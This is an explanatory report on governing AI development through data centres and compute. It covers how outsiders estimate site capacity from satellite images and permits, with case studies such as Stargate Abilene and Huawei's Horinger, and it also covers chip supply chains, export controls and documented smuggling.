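# Data centres as a lever for governing AI development

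## What an AI data centre is and why it can be governed

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that houses the specialised chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest use as much electricity as a city. Developers of the most capable AI models need these sites, and governments have begun to treat them as a place to monitor, steer or stop AI development. This is usually called compute governance, "compute" meaning the computing power that AI uses. Some of it is already policy. In October 2022, for instance, the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Other ideas, such as a cap on the compute one company may own, remain proposals.

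How much governing data centres can achieve depends partly on whether outsiders can find, count and control the machines. It also depends on how much AI progress relies on compute, since limiting compute slows progress only to that extent.

### From chip to campus

The basic component of an AI data centre is the AI chip, a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, whose H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google and Amazon design their own. Training a leading model on one chip would take far too long, so operators combine many. A server contains several AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in tall cabinets called racks, and a fast network links the racks into a cluster that can work on one task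 like a single computer. A building may hold one or more clusters, and a campus is a set of such buildings on one site.

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and the exchange is faster when they are close together. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack as its standard example. The rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, with a footprint of about half a square metre. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, while a rack in a non-AI data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

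Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space. A liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the room. A chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, then moves the heat into the outside air, either by drawing air across its coils or through a tower in which part of the water evaporates. This equipment is bulky and has to stand outdoors, as do the substation that connects the site to the grid and the diesel generators that cover power cuts. All of it is therefore visible in satellite images. The plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 such generators.

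Statements about a site's power can differ by a factor of two because people mean different things by it. Each chip has a rated maximum power. IT power is what all the computers draw, including memory and network equipment, and facility power adds cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of sites assumes by default that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance bring average consumption down to between 60% and 80% of capacity.

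Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, illustrates the scale of an AI data centre. Epoch AI compared six sources on its power capacity and estimated 147 megawatts of facility power per building. The developer, Crusoe, planned 1.2 gigawatts in total, which implies about eight buildings. The site covers 3.5 square kilometres, and Epoch AI put its cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025.

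### Operations, capacity and training time

Compute has two measures that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures capacity, which is how fast a chip, a cluster or a data centre can compute.

Different sites use different chips, so Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1.979 × 10¹⁵, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are a compact format now common in training. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

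These figures come from data sheets, and real performance can differ considerably. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training runs also fall well short of peak capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A workload's utilisation is the share of peak capacity it achieves, and 30% is a reasonable working assumption for a large training run.

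With that assumption, anyone who knows how many chips a site holds can work out how long a training run would take there. A million H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI projected for Abilene by November 2026, deliver

1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP then takes 10²⁷ ÷ (5.9 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or about 20 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes under five hours on the same hardware, or about 20 days on a hundredth of it (10,000 H100-equivalents).

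| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 days | 195 days | 5.3 years |
| 100,000 | 47 hours | 20 days | 195 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 hours | 47 hours | 20 days |

These times assume that the whole site is used for one training run. They shrink as utilisation rises, so the 20 days become 15 at 40%. A real training run provides a rough check on whether they are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, that would take a little over three months, or ten days with a million H100-equivalents.

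A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes three weeks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government, takes more than six months. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes over five years, by which time the model would be out of date. Regulators therefore have few sites to consider for frontier runs, but a great many for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

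Developers use the same chips for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas before the developer commits to a large run. The final training run produces the model that the company releases, and inference means running a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Within research and development, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A regulator who counts an owner's chips can therefore learn what the owner could train, but very little about what the owner is using them for.

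### Growth of world capacity

AI computing capacity is growing fast. The AI chips sold in a quarter now have about 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That rate doubles sales every nine months, but it is down from roughly sixfold annual growth in 2023. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists its predecessor, Colossus, as the leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster than chip sales, at about five times a year since 2020. If both rates hold, each year's largest training run will use a bigger share of the world's capacity than the last. The United States has received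 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so two governments have more than four-fifths of it on their territory.

### The argument for governing compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case that most later proposals build on. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They first note that models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute, so a very large training run is a sign that someone is building a model with unusual abilities. They then argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI.

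Compute is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, and that site needs building permits, a grid connection and cooling plant. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described supercomputers drawing up to dozens of megawatts. The largest sites now approach a gigawatt, which strengthens the case for detectability. Data and algorithms are files that leave no comparable trace, and Sastry and colleagues rate both low on detectability. They also concede that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. A more common problem was that most large data centres then held general-purpose hardware, so finding one was little evidence of AI work.

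It is also excludable, meaning that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one user's program occupies the chip, no one else can use that computing power. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the copies remain if the original is deleted. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of algorithms as low and that of data as medium. Owners can keep either private, but lose control once they publish.

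Whoever holds the chips can deny others access to them, and the holder is often not the developer. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government could cut off a developer through these suppliers. It could not do much about a model that already exists, because a trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run the model elsewhere.

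The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and data sheets give the speed, memory and bandwidth of each type, so a law can set a numerical limit that inspectors can check. The authors rate data and algorithms as medium on this property. They find human talent, which AI development also needs, even harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field. The authors also distinguish the capacity of hardware from the compute that went into a particular model. A million H100-equivalents can perform at most about 6 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations in a year. That limits what their owner can have trained, but it doesn't show whether the operations went into one very large model or into answering customers' questions.

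Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 one company, TSMC of Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produced. Entering the industry is slow and expensive, so governments have a few places to count chips or hold them back. The authors rate supply chain concentration as low for data, which has no such bottleneck, and medium for algorithms. Competitors and rival governments are working harder to change this property than the other three.

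Sastry and colleagues expect rules on how people use AI, like those most industries face for their products, but think them insufficient for the gravest risks. A single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run, so once the weights are in circulation nobody can find every copy. Small-scale use can also cause great harm. A model would need to design a dangerous pathogen only once, since people could then share the design. Both points favour acting during training, when the developer still needs a large and conspicuous cluster.

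I find no serious dispute that these properties belong to compute in large quantities.

Controlling compute is less effective for governing models that need little of it. Some specialised models have striking abilities despite taking little compute to train, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The paper acknowledges both limits and recommends excluding small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy.

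### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three ways for one or more governments to use data centres to govern AI. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI and on what scale. Officials can estimate much of this from public information about data centres. They can also keep an international register of AI chips, monitor workloads by methods that keep the content private, or require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs. Every such scheme collects commercially and strategically valuable information in one place, which makes the regulator a target for spies.

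Allocation means changing who has compute and for what purpose. The United States and Britain already fund computing facilities for academic researchers, who cannot match the budgets of industry. More ambitious versions would direct compute towards defensive or other beneficial uses, pool it in a joint international project, or change the pace of AI progress. The danger is that whoever allocates the compute gains a lot of power over everyone who needs it.

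Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule. A regulator could do this through allocation, by having a cloud company withdraw its chips from the offender. Other proposals build the rule into the hardware. Limits on the links between chips would prevent an owner from joining too many into one cluster, remote controls could disable chips, and a risky training run might need the consent of several parties to start. Some of the authors' ideas were in pilot use in 2024 and others still needed basic research, and the authors disagreed about which were desirable at all. Enforcement of any kind also depends on visibility, because a court can punish a company for an unsafe training run only if someone has found out that the run took place.

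## Measuring a large data centre from outside

Governments can order owners to declare their data centres, but outsiders can already learn a good deal about the largest ones without permission. The most extensive public effort, Epoch AI's database, covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at the end of November 2026. The researchers locate a site, estimate its power from the equipment outside the buildings, and work out how many chips that power could supply and how fast those chips can compute. They can see the cooling plant but not the chips, so the estimates become less certain at each step.

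### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI usually begins its search for a data centre by collecting company announcements, news reports, social media posts and entries in other organisations' databases, which often narrow the location to a town or county. For example, the researchers first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with big buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Searching for one site can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

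From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features:

- Cooling equipment, which stands around the building or on its roof. It consists of rectangular units with fans on top, though the fans sometimes appear only as dark holes.
- Backup generators, which stand in rows beside the building. They are rectangular too, and exhaust stacks may stick up from them.
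- A substation. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China a building often covers it.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, adds some practical hints in its own guide to such images, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Generators have no fans, which distinguishes them from cooling units, and a large building with nothing but trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The guide also warns that designs vary between companies and countries, and that a substation next to a data hall may serve a different customer.

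Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive often, and their ten-metre pixels are sharp enough to show when a builder clears land or finishes a roof. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs pixels of 30 centimetres or less and has to buy the images from a commercial vendor. FAS puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at between hundreds and several thousand dollars, and cloud can hide the site. According to the guide, analysts probably could not find data centres from images alone, because the buildings are too generic. The Mississippi search is consistent with this, since the researchers already knew the county and the company.

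Permit applications provide many of the missing details. In the United States, a company that wants to build a data centre must apply to local authorities, many of which put the documents online. Air-quality permits are especially useful because diesel generators pollute the air, so the application lists how many there will be and how much power each can supply. Operators often install enough generators to carry the site's peak load, in which case their combined capacity is a rough measure of that load. But the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup, so an estimate based on generators alone would be too low. Applications may also contain blueprints, an exact address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

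Companies also publish figures in reports, in calls with investors and on social media. These can be more precise than anything an outsider could measure, but the companies choose what to disclose and when.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant indicates how much power the computers can draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team focuses on cooling because it often has little direct information about power.

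To turn fans into megawatts, the researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They found that a unit's capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Epoch AI fits separate models for air-cooled chillers and for cooling towers, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

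The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the computers' power by the usual ratio of 1.2 or 1.4 then gives the facility's power.

The next formula converts IT power into a number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated maximum of one AI chip. The server overhead is a multiplier that accounts for the other hardware in the chip's server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, is a multiplier for the computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so each chip needs about 1.74 times its rated power when this other hardware is included. The researchers use the same factor for chips from other manufacturers.

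Epoch AI then converts the number of chips into H100-equivalents in the usual way, from each chip's peak 8-bit speed. Both steps require knowing the type of chip, which satellites can't see. Sometimes the owner has announced it. Otherwise Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was buying at the time, and assumes that they go into service about three months after the sale. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, and for a Google building from early 2026, a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips. If a company discloses the number of chips, Epoch AI can calculate the IT power from that instead. It trusts this method more, but rarely has the information for it.

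### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is unusually well documented. Satellite images show substations, a gas power plant and, beside the buildings, rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the researchers recognised as air-cooled chillers. The developer, Crusoe, published the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Epoch AI's figure of 147 megawatts of facility power per building is based on six sources, which include direct statements and results from the cooling and chip formulas. Their values ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

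Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the corresponding IT power as 103 megawatts per building, so facility power is about 1.43 times IT power. It assumes that the first building contains 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. OpenAI had said that Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks of this type in June 2025. The calculation then runs as follows:

147 MW ÷ 1.43 ≈ 103 MW of IT power

103 MW ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 2.06 kW per chip, with all overheads

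2.06 kW ÷ 1.74 ≈ 1.2 kW for the chip alone

Each chip counts as slightly more than 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each building has about 127,000. The eight buildings total 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two B200 processors, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean the smaller number. Figures from another site support this reading. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a SpaceX securities filing that gives about 210 megawatts for 110,000 GB200 processors in Memphis, or 1.9 kilowatts each. Excluding IT overhead, an Abilene building has 1.8 kilowatts per processor if it holds 50,000 processors, but only 0.9 if it holds 100,000.

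The researchers also have to decide when each building started operating, which a finished exterior alone doesn't show. In an image from 26 September 2025, the first building had many cars parked neatly beside it, while the second still had trucks and construction equipment. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. By March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked complete, but there were fewer cars, and in April Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of operations at the third and fourth buildings to late May.

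On 10 September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. That is exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 megawatts per building. The match is only somewhat reassuring, because Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI counts them from 1 November, assuming that the eighth would take as long to finish as the third had from a similar stage. About a quarter of the site's estimated capacity therefore depends on extrapolation from earlier buildings.

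### A successful check and a large error

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allowed the researchers to test the cooling formula against an official document. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these dimensions the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one ton of cooling, and a ton in a cooling tower removes 4,396 watts of heat:

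144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the model can estimate the size of a cooling tower, but not that it can estimate the computers' power from that size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 megawatts, well under half the cooling capacity. Spare towers or a cautious design might explain the gap. An analyst who assumed that cooling capacity closely matched IT power would overestimate the site's IT power.

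Omaha also shows how much these estimates depend on the type of chip. The three operating buildings have the same estimated power, but Epoch AI assigns about 40,000 H100-equivalents to the first, 48,000 to the second and 111,000 to the third, because the researchers assume that the later buildings hold newer Google chips. If Google filled the third building with older chips, the estimate for it could be more than double the true figure, and the error would not be visible in the images.

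The cooling model failed badly at Fairwater, Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for the same fan area, and the formula returned 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because that figure was implausible for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, now gives the first building 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure, based on company disclosures and regulatory filings instead of the cooling model. A similar mistake would be harder to notice at a site with fewer records, or if it made the result wrong by a factor of two.

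According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's value, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where the researchers could compare the model's results with another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same data. Overall, they judge that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site they estimate at 100 megawatts, that means the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts in four cases out of five.

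Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS cites their argument but replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity. They were right about chips, since Epoch AI's researchers get the chip type from sales data and company statements.

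Forecasts are less reliable than estimates of existing buildings. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that the first phase of Fairwater would open in March 2026, and Microsoft opened it in April. It also predicted that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt of facility power in February and Abilene in July. Both took about four months longer than predicted. The errors are larger for buildings that have been planned but not started. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts of facility power from four buildings by late 2027, and described the figure as more speculative than most. By May 2026 Microsoft was preparing the ground for nine smaller buildings in place of the last two. The projection is now 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the spring of 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts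 of facility power at Microsoft's usual ratio of facility to IT power. A regulator can expect forecast dates for a new site to be wrong by a few months once construction is well advanced, and should put little weight on forecasts made earlier.

### The largest sites and their owners' claims

The world's largest operating data centre is overtaken several times a year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with 946. By the end of the month Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 megawatts and taken the lead. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips perform more operations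 per watt.

These are the five largest sites by IT power, according to Epoch AI in late November 2026:

| Data centre | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

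New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, where by these estimates a megawatt supports only about two thirds as many H100-equivalents as at Abilene. A limit on a data centre's power would therefore restrict New Carlisle more than Abilene, while a limit on its computing capacity would restrict Abilene more.

Colossus 2 also shows how outsiders can test a company's statements. On 19 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's satellite image showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. That much cooling would not have been enough for the 550,000 chips the company advertised, even in winter.

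By mid-June the site had grown, and the researchers could compare three sources. The SpaceX filing implied at least 830 megawatts for the servers, or 946 megawatts of IT power after multiplying by the overhead of 1.14. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts, and the gas turbines and other power supply about 900. Epoch AI used the filing's figure. The estimates from the physical equipment were 5% to 10% lower, well within the method's usual error, so they support the company's figure without confirming it exactly.

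FAS documents a similar case in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was still incomplete in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April announcement it moved the completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

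Images have also helped to enforce an environmental rule. The older Colossus data centre in Memphis had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After complaints from residents, xAI began to remove the surplus, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12. FAS points out that a satellite could also have detected the excess. The excess was easy to detect because the turbines stood outdoors, where anyone could count them, whereas exceeding a limit on chips or training runs would produce no such visible sign.

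### Huawei's site at Horinger

Most of the sites above are in the United States, where permits and statements to investors supplement the images. China publishes less of this information. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the site's capacity.

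The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the one beside it has no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the south and west zones have far more cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space, so the researchers concluded that the north zone probably does not house powerful AI chips. They excluded it and used the cooling model to estimate 286 megawatts of IT power for the four remaining finished buildings.

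Epoch AI's researchers looked for signs of activity in satellite images to find out which buildings were in operation. What appeared to be condensed water vapour hung over at least one cooling tower. In other images, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and a turning blade moves between them. Three of the buildings showed such signs. For the fourth, *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government notice that the building had passed a completion procedure in September 2026. The researchers allowed three months for installing the servers and expect the building to start operating in December.

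They then reduced the power figures because some racks may be empty. Reported occupancy across the Horinger district is about 76%, which lowers the figure for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216. The three running buildings account for 170 megawatts. Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier than the district average.

Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips at the site from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated that it had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to roughly 0.76 H100s, and the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. To check whether this was plausible, they calculated that the site would have used 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026.

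The interval is wide, with an upper end almost four times the lower, but even the upper end suggests a large gap between China and the United States. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Colossus 2 has since grown, and using its late-November figure lowers the share to between 5% and 6%. At the top of the interval, the share would still be under 10%. The gap is smaller in megawatts, with Horinger at about a seventh of Colossus 2's IT power, because Huawei's chips perform far fewer operations per watt.

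The method is less good at measuring small changes. An inspector could not tell from these data whether Horinger exceeded a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the images are consistent with values on both sides of the limit. The images also do not show what Huawei will add. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building now under construction should open. One unconfirmed report suggests that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

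### How much of the world's compute the database covers

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It calculates this share by comparing the capacity of the sites in the database with a total it derives from chip sales. When the project started in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute.

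The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It leaves out many older sites and most of those below about 100 megawatts, so the other half is not necessarily secret. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller data centres could add up to a lot of compute, and that some are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them. Sites that an owner has deliberately concealed are even harder to find.

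Some large data centres are difficult to measure even when their locations are known. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. If so, visible cooling will become a more reliable sign of capacity. For now, a search for fans and chillers alone would miss part of Amazon's capacity.

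### Who uses the machines, and for what

Images and permits can show where a data centre is and roughly how large it is, but they reveal much less about who uses it. The owner of the land, the owner of the chips and the company that trains models on them are often different, and the contracts between them are often secret. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of Omaha, although Google owns the chips there, and lists OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of Fairwater in Wisconsin. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor use it too, and the equipment outside doesn't show how they divide the capacity. Adding up the sites associated with a developer can therefore give a very misleading total, because it may include machines that someone else rents and omit some that the developer rents elsewhere.

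The level of activity is also hard to judge, because the cooling formula measures the power a site could use. Heat provides some evidence of how much it actually uses. The monitoring company SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Fairwater on 20 August 2026 and found that some sections of a cooling array were distinctly warm and others were not, which it interpreted as a partial or still increasing load. Satellites may eventually make such observations routine. FAS notes that HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels.

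A thermal image does not show which kind of workload is running, because training runs, experiments and inference all heat the same chips. To tell them apart, an inspector would need records from the operator or a way to check the machines themselves.

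## Following the chips and the customers who rent them

An outsider who cannot see inside a data centre can still track the chips that go into it. Every advanced AI chip passes through a handful of factories before it is installed, and the operator of every rented chip knows who is paying for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used its ability to track chips from these factories to limit China's access to computing power, by requiring licences to export them. In November 2026 it began to use operators' knowledge of their customers too, by requiring licences for chips that stay in other countries but serve Chinese customers over the internet.

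### From the factory to the rack

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory builds up circuits layer by layer. The factory prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. The company ships a few dozen of these machines a year. None has gone to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019. Chinese factories can still make AI chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes more steps and spoils more chips.

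TSMC uses ASML's machines to make processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and most other designers. A wafer spends roughly three months in the factory. TSMC also does much of the packaging, mounting a processor and its memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon that connects them. For much of 2023 and 2024, packaging limited the supply of Nvidia's chips more than processor production did.

The memory comes from other companies. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically, because ordinary memory can't deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024 the US government restricted its sale to China, so a Chinese designer that finds a factory to make its processors still has to find memory for them.

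A government can use these few companies to limit how many advanced chips exist and who may order them. Withholding a lithography machine takes years to have its full effect. TSMC can stop serving a designer within months, but only if it knows who the designer is. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights opened a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come through another Chinese company. Under current US rules, factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

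After packaging, more companies handle the chips. Companies such as Foxconn and Supermicro build them into servers, which distributors and cloud companies buy. Most smuggling happens at this stage. TSMC knows who designed a chip and Nvidia knows who bought it, but neither necessarily knows which building it ends up in.

### Documented smuggling

Chinese companies can legally import some Nvidia chips, including the H20 and, with a licence, the H200, but not the newer and much faster Blackwell chips. For *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted chips. She wrote the report for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks.

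Kondi found in procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In the trade data she found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 450 chips at $30,000 each.

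Together, these quantities come to about 1% of the chips in a single building at Abilene. Kondi says they almost certainly understate the true volume, since she counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to leave chips out of documents.

The suspected volume is much larger, and most of it concerns one company, Singapore-based Megaspeed. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that Kondi cites. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that Megaspeed is suspected of funnelling at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that only some of the chips may have gone to China. None of these sums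 is a proven quantity of smuggled chips. They measure different things, and they cannot all cover the same period and goods, because the suspected diversion is larger than the reported imports.

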